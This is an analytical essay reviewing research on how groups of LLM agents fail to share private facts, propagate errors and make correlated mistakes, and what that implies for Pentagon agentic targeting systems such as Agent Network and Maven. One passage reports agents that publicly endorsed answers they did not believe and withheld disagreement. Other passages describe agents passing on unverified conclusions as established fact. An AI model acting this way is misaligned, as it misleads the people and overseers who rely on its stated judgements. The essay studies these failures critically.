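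The researchers then tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta on all 65 tasks. Groups with divided facts averaged 30.1 percent after discussion, compared with 80.7 percent for single agents with all the facts. Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro did best with divided facts, at 67 percent, but it scored 98 percent when it had all of them. Discussion did not improve GPT-5-Nano's score. Neither a model's size nor its skill at solving the full problem reliably predicted how well it pooled facts.

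The 80.7 percent score with full information is partly a result of how the researchers chose the tasks, at least for GPT-4.1. That model wrote 57 of the 65 tasks, and the researchers kept only those that GPT-4.1 agents usually solved with all the facts and usually failed with their own share. The low score after discussion is not a result of this selection, because the researchers did not select tasks for failure at that stage. But hidden profiles are deliberately misleading, so the results are little guide to how often agents would fail when the shared facts point to the right answer.

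### What helps agents pool their facts

To find out whether agents failed to share facts or failed to use them, Li and colleagues changed the discussion on 18 of the tasks.

| Type of discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 4% | 17% |
| An extra agent summarises each round | 24% | 71% |
| Agents exchange key facts and doubts before deciding | 80% | 73% |
| Every agent must disclose all its facts at the start | 93% | 98% |

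Once all the facts had been shared, the agents nearly always used them correctly, so their main weakness was in sharing them. The summarising agent helped GPT-4.1 much less, because it could summarise only what the other agents had shared.

In the structured exchange, each agent gave one or two relevant facts per round and a reason why the leading option might be wrong. This is a realistic remedy because nobody told the agents that their information differed. The size of the gain may be unusual, though, because Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 55 percent on the whole benchmark with ordinary discussion but only 17 percent on these 18 tasks. Either the tasks were exceptionally hard for it or something else in the set-up differed.

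Simply telling agents to share everything worked less well. It raised GPT-4.1's score on the three original tasks from about 23 to 47 percent, and longer discussion eventually lowered it. Asking one of four agents to dissent raised GPT-4.1's score to 49 percent but cut Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 89 to 31 percent. A designated dissenter may therefore help a group that agrees too quickly but disrupt one that already shares its facts well.

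In the same study, larger groups did worse. Groups of three averaged 51 percent and groups of seven only 2 percent. This fits the arithmetic of shared facts, but the evidence is thin because the study used only five tasks for each of the larger group sizes, and groups of six did better than groups of five.

Later work focuses on managing the discussion. Babu and colleagues, one of whom works at the US Army Cyber Institute, built a controller that prompts each agent to estimate how likely each answer is. If the group becomes confident without new evidence, the controller can prompt an agent to challenge the leading answer. If the discussion becomes repetitive, it can prompt the agent that has spoken least for a new fact. Across 12 models, the controller improved accuracy on hidden-profile tasks, and groups using it sometimes outperformed groups in which every agent had all the facts.

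The controller also has a limited statistical guarantee. The guarantee bounds how much worse each step in the discussion is than the best available step, according to a score that penalises uncertainty, disagreement, repetition, length and premature agreement. It does not bound the chance that the final answer is wrong, so a group that confidently agrees on the wrong answer could still get a good score.

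Agents may also keep doubts to themselves. In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026), each agent recorded a private answer, published an answer to the group and chose whether to share one of its documents. Comparing the two answers showed when an agent publicly supported an answer it did not believe. Groups gained less from discussion when members held back their disagreement.

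### Sharing conclusions without the evidence

Agents that share only their conclusions can lose information even if they are completely open. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) compares exchanges of probabilities, exchanges of facts and exchanges that begin with questions. It examines whether each kind can carry the information a task requires, and whether the agents then select and use the right facts.

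Suppose the bridge in the evacuation task floods if and only if the river is high and the dam releases water, and that each has an independent 30 percent chance. Before anyone has evidence, the chance of a flood is 9 percent. An agent who knows only one of these facts puts it at 30 percent, even though the two facts together make a flood certain.

If they exchange only these figures, averaging them still gives 30 percent. A common formula for combining two judgements works with odds, where the odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p):

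combined odds = (first agent's odds × second agent's odds) / original odds.

In this example, the formula gives odds of (0.43 × 0.43) / 0.099, or about 1.86, which is a probability of 65 percent. But if the agents exchange the two facts, they know that the bridge will flood. The formula fails because it assumes that each agent's evidence counts separately, but these two facts matter only in combination. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* includes tasks in which this assumption fails by a known amount.

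An air-defence officer who receives a track's label without the evidence for it has the same problem. One of the designs in *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) remedies this with a shared noticeboard where only an agent that has read everything may draw a conclusion. The experiments also include cases closer to a large military staff, in which each agent can read very little and no single agent can collect everything.

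### Where recorded workflows go wrong

Hidden-profile tasks isolate one kind of failure. For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues studied what goes wrong in ordinary work. They collected more than 1,600 traces, or records of agents working through a task, from seven popular software frameworks. They closely analysed 150 traces with expert human annotators and identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and failures to verify the result.

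The annotators agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, which measures agreement beyond chance. If two annotators would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.88 means they agreed 94 percent of the time. But a language model labelled the full collection, so counts of how often agents withheld information or failed to verify a result depend partly on how that model applied the labels.

*EAIR* (2026) did not treat those labels as reliable. It gave 100 of the traces to an auditing agent, without the labels or the correct answers, and the auditor reported a problem in 29 of them. In several frameworks, one agent's error or doubt got lost when it handed over its work, and the next agent treated the result as an established fact or as independent confirmation. Something similar happened on the Vincennes, where an aircraft described as a possible F-14 was being called an F-14 within a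 minute. The figure of 29 is uncertain because the automatic checks confirmed only that the auditor's citations led to real passages, not that it interpreted them correctly.

*From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted a single error in the first agent's instructions and tracked its spread. Where agents worked in a chain, the error passed from one to the next. In the paper's model, an agent is at greater risk when it has several misinformed colleagues. If each alone has a 20 percent chance of convincing it, three together have a 49 percent chance (1 − 0.8³). The experiment shows how an error spreads after it enters the group, but not how often the first agent would make one.

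Studies of failed runs, like studies of military accidents, can leave out cases in which the same problems did no harm. A later catalogue, *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), states that its method can miss communication problems in runs that end correctly.

### How errors grow under different arrangements

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues compared successful and failed work under controlled conditions. They ran nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on web research, financial analysis, office work, planning in Minecraft, programming and computer administration. Each agent arrangement had the same total reasoning budget.

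In the independent arrangement, agents worked without communicating, and a program joined their answers. In the centralised arrangement, a coordinating agent assigned and checked the work. In the decentralised arrangement, agents debated one another. The hybrid arrangement combined a coordinator with some direct discussion between agents.

| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Error growth in the traces | Rate of overlooking known facts |
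|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 | 15.8–25.2% |
| Independent | 37.0% | 17.2 | 24.1% |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 7.8 | 11.2% |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 4.4 | 8.3% |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 5.1 | Not reported |

The paper reports that errors grew 17.2 times under the independent arrangement and 4.4 times under the centralised one. The researchers estimated these factors from the text the agents produced, as a measure of extra work caused by coordination failures, so the first figure does not mean that independent agents gave 17 times as many wrong answers. That figure is hard to interpret because the independent agents exchanged no messages and had no recorded coordination failures.

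The final results differed far less. Independent groups failed 63 percent of the tasks and single agents 53.4 percent, a ratio of about 1.2. Centralised groups failed almost exactly as often as single agents. The trace-level factor did not significantly predict performance after the researchers accounted for other differences between the arrangements.

"Independent" here means that the agents did not communicate. Their mistakes may still have been related, whereas the arithmetic of four reviewers assumes unrelated mistakes. The program also did not compare the agents' answers or take a vote, so this was a weak way to use several agents.

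The rates of overlooked facts are more relevant to whether agents assessed the whole situation. Adding a coordinator cut these rates to about a third of the highest single-agent rate, and debate also reduced them. But adding a coordinator did not raise the overall success rate, probably because exchanging messages left agents less time for reasoning.

The kind of task affected performance more than how the agents were organized. In financial analysis, one agent could study company filings while another followed regulation and the news. A coordinator raised the success rate from 35 to 63 percent. In Minecraft, where each step depends on the last, every group did worse than a single agent. One group assigned an agent to check an inventory that all its agents could already see.

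Dividing the work among agents also tended to hurt performance when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites other work in which single agents with the same tools and information often matched or beat groups at much lower cost. A designer who can give one agent all the tools and information may have little reason to use several. A military force often lacks that option, because secrecy, distance and legal responsibility can prevent any one person from having all the facts.

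### Different models that make the same mistake

A second model's value as a check on the first depends on whether the two make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected from random choice. Among 349 models in another collection, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent expected from random choice.

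Models' mistakes were more alike when the models came from the same company, but also when more accurate models came from different companies. A customer who buys the two best models from different suppliers may therefore get models whose mistakes are more alike than expected.

These figures measure how similar two models' mistakes are when both are wrong. They do not show how likely the second model is to miss the first model's error, which is what a reviewer needs to know. Mistakes in the answer key could also exaggerate the similarity, because the researchers would count two models' matching correct answers as a shared error.

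In another test, models judged other models' answers. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. This test more closely resembles one agent reviewing another's work.

In a simulated job market, each of 20 firms chose a model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3 percent if the firms had ranked people randomly and independently. Some of the agreement between firms is legitimate, since an unsuitable applicant should rank low everywhere, but the result shows that the judgements of 20 reviewers can be far from independent.

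More capable models may not solve the problem. The position paper *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) claims that groups of larger models reach almost complete agreement and correct few errors, while smaller models stay more independent. On HiddenBench, Gemini-2.5-Pro pooled facts better than the smaller Gemini models, but the GPT-5 models did little better than GPT-4.1-Mini.

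### Older models and artificial tasks

The low HiddenBench scores are the findings most likely to be out of date. They come from models released in 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released much stronger ones. In November 2026 *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* still cited the 30.1 percent average as evidence that pooling fails, but the results behind that average already ranged from almost no benefit to 67 percent correct. The specific scores in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* will probably go out of date quickly too.

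The need for agents to share private facts should last longer, because even a perfect reasoner cannot use a fact it doesn't have. Models may also keep making similar errors, since the more accurate models had more similar errors. But the multiple-choice data come from older models, so the percentages may differ for current ones.

The experiments are harder than military work in some respects. Hidden-profile tasks are designed so that the information all the agents share points to the wrong answer, and in most of these tests no one tells the agents that their information differs. Someone designing a military system would know that the intelligence agent and the airspace agent hold different records, and could require each to report certain facts.

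The experiments are also easier than military operations in other respects. A HiddenBench agent has one or two private facts, all of them true, and can disclose them in a few sentences. An intelligence database may contain thousands of records about a single area, some out of date, and an agent that disclosed them all could make the one that mattered hard to find. The agents in these tests also didn't have to deal with an enemy trying to deceive them or act within a minute, before a missile arrived.

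HiddenBench also requires agents to choose one of the listed options, so it does not measure whether a group that lacks a decisive fact would recognise this and ask to wait, which would have been the right decision at Kunduz.

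## Which accident patterns an agentic military workflow would repeat

None of these experiments involved a military staff, but the United States is already building agents for planning and targeting. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent an AI strategy to the leaders of his department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The strategy (Department of War, 2026) sets up seven leading projects, two of which are mainly about agents. Agent Network covers battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", and Enterprise Agents covers office work.

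### Agents for planning and targeting

The Department of War launched Agent Network on 25 June 2026 with its Pacific, Southern and European commands. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders. The Pentagon promised new targeting options "within seconds" and said that the network does not select or strike targets autonomously (Defense One, *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, 2026). The agents will also recommend courses of action and speed up coordination that staff now do by hand (MeriTalk, *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*). One of the first uses is predictive targeting.

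Thunderforge is an older planning project. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office, gave Scale AI a prototype contract for it. Scale AI supplies the agents, Microsoft the language model and Anduril a software platform, according to DefenseScoop (2025). The customers are the Indo-Pacific and European commands, which want help developing campaigns, allocating resources and making strategic assessments (Defense One, 2025). According to the contract announcement quoted by MeriTalk, the agents simulate wargames and refine proposed courses of action. Indo-Pacific Command later planned to use this work in Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff play against a simulated enemy, according to Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise*.

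Maven, the targeting system that staff used before the Minab strike, has also grown. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg made it a programme of record, which gives it stable funding. Every regional command already used it, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). After Minab, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a proposed target, looking for facts that would disqualify it and errors that human reviewers may have missed. According to the Los Angeles Times, a person familiar with the work said the functions had already caught some anomalies. That is encouraging, but the source did not say how many anomalies they had caught or how many errors they had missed.

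Other agents do routine work. Google is supplying them to the Pentagon's workforce of three million, at first only on unclassified networks, as Bloomberg's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026) reports.

Officials have published little about how these systems divide tasks. The clearest example comes from Army Cyber Command, whose Task Force Lexington has "mapped out" a whole Cyber Protection Team made of agents, with roles that include network analysts and analytic support (*ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*, 2026). This team would defend computer networks, not choose targets. Because the agents would fill the same roles as a human team, they may also have its gaps.

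Officials have described what the agents in the targeting projects will produce. They have said much less about which records each agent can read, whether an agent receives the original evidence or only another agent's conclusion, and whether any agent can pause the work. Those details largely determine which of the six accident patterns would recur.

### Split information

Software would help most here. At Kunduz, air headquarters had the hospital's coordinates when it received the target's coordinates, less than a minute before the first shot. A program could have compared them almost instantly and warned the staff. This would not have required a language model, because calculating the distance between two points is simple arithmetic. But the crew sent the target's coordinates by voice, so someone would still have had to enter them into the program.

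Agents on one network also avoid the incompatible radios that the Black Hawks and F-15s had. But aircraft would still need a link to the network, and the gunship at Kunduz lost its data link five hours before it fired.

Hegseth's strategy could bring more records together. He ordered every part of the department to catalogue its data and systems. An office that refuses a data request from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office must justify the refusal within seven days. If offices comply, an analyst's remark is less likely to stay in a tool that targeting staff cannot search.

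However, access to the records is not enough. In the HiddenBench tests, agents that each held some of the facts usually failed to combine them unless Li and colleagues made every agent disclose its facts at the start. If designers required this disclosure, agents would avoid much of this pattern, but otherwise they would probably repeat it. Either way, secrecy rules will continue to separate some records.

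### Assumed checks

Agents would probably lead more people to rely on checks that they only assume are being done. Before the Minab strike, some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag stale intelligence, but apparently it did not. Palantir has since added such a function, so their expectation is now partly correct, and a busy reviewer has a better reason not to look for stale intelligence. The reviewer may not know which kinds of error the function can find.

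The experiment in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* showed that sharing the work with a human partner can make people check less. An artificial partner could have a larger or smaller effect. Agents showed a similar weakness in several of the workflows that *EAIR* examined, where one agent treated another's output as an established fact or as independent confirmation.

This is made worse because the output looks professional. An agent can draft a legal review that reads like a lawyer's work even if the agent has read only the label "naval facility" and never checked it. An officer who sees a target proposal, a harm estimate and a legal review may think three specialists have examined the building.

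Software can record every check more easily than an overworked staff can. A useful record would give the source, its date and what the agent compared it with. An entry such as "Function confirmed from an image taken on 1 December" lets the officer see what was checked and how old the evidence is, unlike "target validated".

### Changed identifiers

Mix-ups over track numbers and coordinates are the easiest pattern to remove. In 1988, track number 4474 referred to a different aircraft within minutes of the Vincennes dropping it. Software can give each object a number that no system reuses, and can store the coordinates in a field that no agent can change.

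Agents risk repeating the confusion at Kunduz when they refer to places in ordinary language, such as "the large compound south-west of the field", as the aircrew and ground force did with "the objective". In the *From Spark to Fire* experiment, a single planted error passed along a chain of agents, so a wrong location that entered early could reach every later document. The experiment used false statements rather than ambiguous names, so it is only indirect evidence.

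At Kunduz, the fire control officer made the first mistake when he deliberately changed the location in the aircraft's system because he thought the new one was right. A fixed coordinate field would not have prevented this, but a program could have caught it by warning that the new location was about 400 metres from the one the Afghans had supplied.

### Common-source errors

Agents would repeat this pattern and could make it worse. According to the Los Angeles Times, the revised Pentagon targeting doctrine calls for shared, standardised data and tells staff not to "rely on local databases". Sharing one database leaves less information scattered across separate systems, but the official database is still MIDB, which held the wrong entry for Minab. If five agents consult only MIDB, their conclusions about what a building is all rest on one source.

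The agents in a military workflow may also share a model. Hegseth wants the newest models in use within 30 days of public release, and the Pentagon plans a common network of agents instead of separate tools for each unit. Agents that run on the same model are likely to misread the same kind of record. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that even different models often choose the same wrong answer.

Hegseth's strategy also encourages competition between small teams and requires components that the department can replace, which could produce a wider mix of models. But the more accurate models tend to make the same mistakes, so buying from several suppliers does less to prevent shared mistakes than giving one agent different evidence, such as a recent photograph.

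### Unheard objections

An agent has no career to protect, and designers can require it to list its doubts in every answer, so some objections should be easier to hear. But this isn't guaranteed. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* reports that some agents did not voice their disagreement.

A recorded doubt also has no effect unless it triggers some action. The camera operator at Kunduz told his colleagues that they should be certain of the target, and they carried on. An agent that can only add a sentence to a report could be ignored in the same way. This pattern will remain unless an agent's warning can halt a proposal before it reaches the people who decide on targets. Pentagon officials emphasise that people will make every targeting decision, but they have said little about whether a warning could do this.

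Developers could easily program a hold that only a named officer could lift, after giving a reason. Such holds suit planned strikes on fixed targets much better than air defence, where waiting can be deadly.

### Practical drift

AWACS crews over northern Iraq had gradually stopped handing helicopters over to the controller responsible for the no-fly zone. Software that runs the same steps every day would not stop doing a handover because it seemed pointless, so this cause of gradual departures from procedure would be less common.

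People would still adapt the system to their own work. They can change an agent's instructions or learn to dismiss a type of warning. They can also come to expect checks that the contract does not guarantee, as some users of Maven apparently did.

Frequent model updates can also change how well a procedure works. In Li and colleagues' experiments, asking one agent to dissent helped one model but badly hurt another. A staff could therefore test a procedure with one model, replace the model a month later and get much worse results with the same written steps. Snook's practical drift is similar in that the written procedure no longer produces what people expect, but here nobody has changed how they work.

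A sensible response is to repeat the tests after every update, using old targets that contain known errors. But Hegseth's strategy lists testing and certification obstacles among the "blockers" the department must eliminate, and gives a monthly Barrier Removal Board the power to waive requirements not set by law. The board could use that power sensibly, but its purpose is to increase speed, so practical drift would probably continue in a different form.

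### A warning that passes through five handovers

In a hypothetical workflow with five agents, the first retrieves intelligence, the second proposes a target, the third estimates civilian harm, the fourth drafts a legal review and the fifth writes a summary for an officer. The first agent finds a note about a new wall and a separate entrance at a naval compound. This warning has to pass through five handovers to reach the officer.

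Suppose each handover keeps the warning with a probability of 0.9. The probability that it reaches the officer is

0.9⁵ = 0.59.

Even if each handover passes the warning on nine times out of ten, the officer would therefore see a proposal without it in 41 percent of cases. In a campaign with ten decisive warnings, the officer would miss about four. The nine-in-ten rate is illustrative, since nobody has published a figure for a military system.

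Each handover can lose the warning in a different way, so each needs a different repair.

| Handover | How the warning could disappear | Design change |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence to target proposal | The form has a space for the building's function but none for doubts | A compulsory field quotes contrary reports and gives their dates |
| Proposal to harm estimate | The third agent receives only coordinates and the label "naval facility" | The agent maps the area from recent images before it reads the label |
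| Harm estimate to legal review | The estimate says "low" and omits the assumption behind it | The estimate states its condition, such as "low if no civilians use the building" |
| Legal review to summary | The fifth agent shortens the text and drops the warning | A program copies every open warning word for word |
| Summary to officer | The officer approves the strike without reading to the end | The approval screen shows open warnings first and requires a written answer |

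Repairing one handover perfectly raises the overall figure only from 59 to 66 percent, because four weak handovers remain. Improving all five from 0.9 to 0.99 raises it to 95 percent. A direct route would do about as well. If the first agent also posted its warnings to a register on the officer's screen, and this worked 90 percent of the time independently of the chain, the warning would arrive in

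1 − (0.41 × 0.1) = 0.96,

or 96 percent of cases.

If the civilian-harm agent had the authority to pause the proposal, the warning would have to get through only two handovers, which it would do 81 percent of the time.

None of this helps if the first agent never finds the note, perhaps because it sits in an unlinked tool, as the remark about Minab did. In that case the warning has no chance of reaching the officer, however good the handovers are. The change to the second handover is the only one in the table that could supply the missing fact. Suppose the civilian-harm agent spots a school in recent images 80 percent of the time. Its warning then has three handovers left, and reaches the officer in

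0.8 × 0.9³ = 0.58,

or 58 percent of cases. With perfect handovers the figure would be 80 percent.

The original figure of 59 percent also depends on the handovers failing independently. Copies of one model may keep and drop the same kinds of warning. In the extreme case, any warning that gets through the first handover gets through all of them, and 90 percent reach the officer. Similar agents are therefore less of a problem in a chain than among reviewers, whose value depends on making different mistakes. But the lost 10 percent would be the same kind of warning every time, perhaps vague remarks about changes at a site.

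More warnings also mean more false alarms. If 200 of 1,000 proposals carried a warning and each took five minutes to check, one officer would need almost 17 hours, and ten officers would need just under two. But if only ten of the 200 warnings were decisive, the officers would find nothing wrong 19 times out of 20 and might start approving proposals without looking. The Patriot crews of 2003 had the opposite habit of trusting alarms that were nearly always false, but in both cases people struggle to respond well because the events are rare.

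### Whether AI would have noticed the school

Albergotti makes the optimists' case that software could easily have found the school in public sources or satellite images. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automatic comparison with public sites such as Google Maps could flag an anomaly for a person to examine.

A shortage of skilled people strengthens this case. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led Project Maven, which produced the Maven system, called targeting a moribund career field. He said he could barely find people for these jobs in 2017, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Agents could reread thousands of old entries every week, which no human staff could do.

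Agents would still need new information to compare the entries with. When the United States updated its North Korean targets from 2017, it had to have satellites take new images. An agent cannot detect a new wall if no one has taken an image of the site since the wall was built. Minab was an easier case because recent images already existed.

An enemy could mark a missile store as a school on an online map, so a match with a public source should send the target to a person instead of removing it automatically. Albergotti writes that military AI mainly helps to identify unknown or moving targets, not to re-examine fixed ones already on a list.

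An agent instructed to search for schools near each target would probably have found this one, as the optimists claim. Their claim is weaker for the systems the Pentagon is building. The Los Angeles Times describes the June 2026 agent project as an effort along these lines, but the official announcement is mainly about getting options to commanders faster. It is unclear whether Agent Network compares targets with public sources.

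### Whether speed outruns verification

Critics doubt that the military will use AI to check more carefully. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

Hegseth's strategy gives them some support. Under the heading "Speed Wins", he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He ordered monthly reports on how fast the leading projects deploy their systems, and said that measures of use and effect on missions should guide future funding. This gives a project leader an incentive to deliver quickly and win users, but a weaker one to find out how often the system fails to recognize a school, unless officials count such errors as part of its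 effect on missions.

Preparing target proposals faster does not shorten the time needed to verify them. If a person needs 30 minutes to check what a building is now used for, checking 1,000 targets takes 500 hours of work, or 25 hours for a team of twenty. A commander who wants to attack sooner must add reviewers, check fewer targets or accept shorter checks.

Faster preparation could also improve verification, because staff who no longer assemble target lists by hand could examine the targets instead. The disagreement is largely about how commanders would use the time saved. In February 2026 they seem to have used it for a very large and rapid first day of attacks. Software does not force that choice, so the critics' argument is strongest as a prediction about how military institutions will behave. Shanahan, who helped bring AI into the military, also put the responsibility on commanders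 and said there was no excuse for failing to verify intelligence.

There is some weak historical evidence for the critics' view. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, found no evidence that Maven's image-recognition software reduced civilian harm in Somalia after US forces introduced it there in December 2017. The headline makes the stronger claim that harm increased. Even if it did, the software may not have been the cause, because the number of strikes or the rules for approving them could have changed at the same time. The Pentagon also keeps secret how many strikes used the software. The study is more useful as evidence against confident claims that AI has already made attacks safer.

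*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a Foreign Policy In Focus commentary, objects that no rule requires the Pentagon to pause, commission an independent audit and account publicly after grave civilian harm. Maven supported almost all of some 13,500 US strikes in Iran, according to the commentary, which cites Reuters. Most of those strikes must have come after the first day. A pause after Minab could have given staff time to look for other outdated entries near civilians, but it would also have given Iran's forces time to recover.

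### Whether an investigation has blamed agents

By early December 2026, no public investigation appeared to have attributed a military accident to an agentic workflow. Minab is the obvious candidate, but the Pentagon had not released its report. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that investigators had examined whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame. The officials thought new technology was unlikely to be the cause and suspected human error.

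Accounts of the language model's role still conflict. The Decoder writes that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reports that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Even if Claude did suggest targets, that would not make it the cause of this error, because the site was already mislabeled when it entered Maven. Maven's involvement alone is also weak evidence of what caused the error, since nearly every strike in the campaign used it.

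AI played a more direct role in an earlier case, though it was not a language model. During the 2019 raid in Syria against the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven's image recognition detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed. The ground commander judged it a threat and called in an attack, which took off one man's right arm and killed his two friends. The survivor said they were farm labourers on their way home. Shabibi, who draws partly on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, writes that the military rejected the survivor's claim and never released the results of a second review.

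The lack of findings against agents is weak evidence that they are safe. Agent Network is only a few months old, and investigators may not have the records they would need to trace a lost warning. Those records include each agent's instructions, the documents it read and the exact output it passed on. Investigators would also need the model version that was running that day, which the department may have replaced within weeks. Investigators of the F/A-18 shootdown in 2003 faced a similar problem, because the Patriot battalion's data recorders were reportedly not working.
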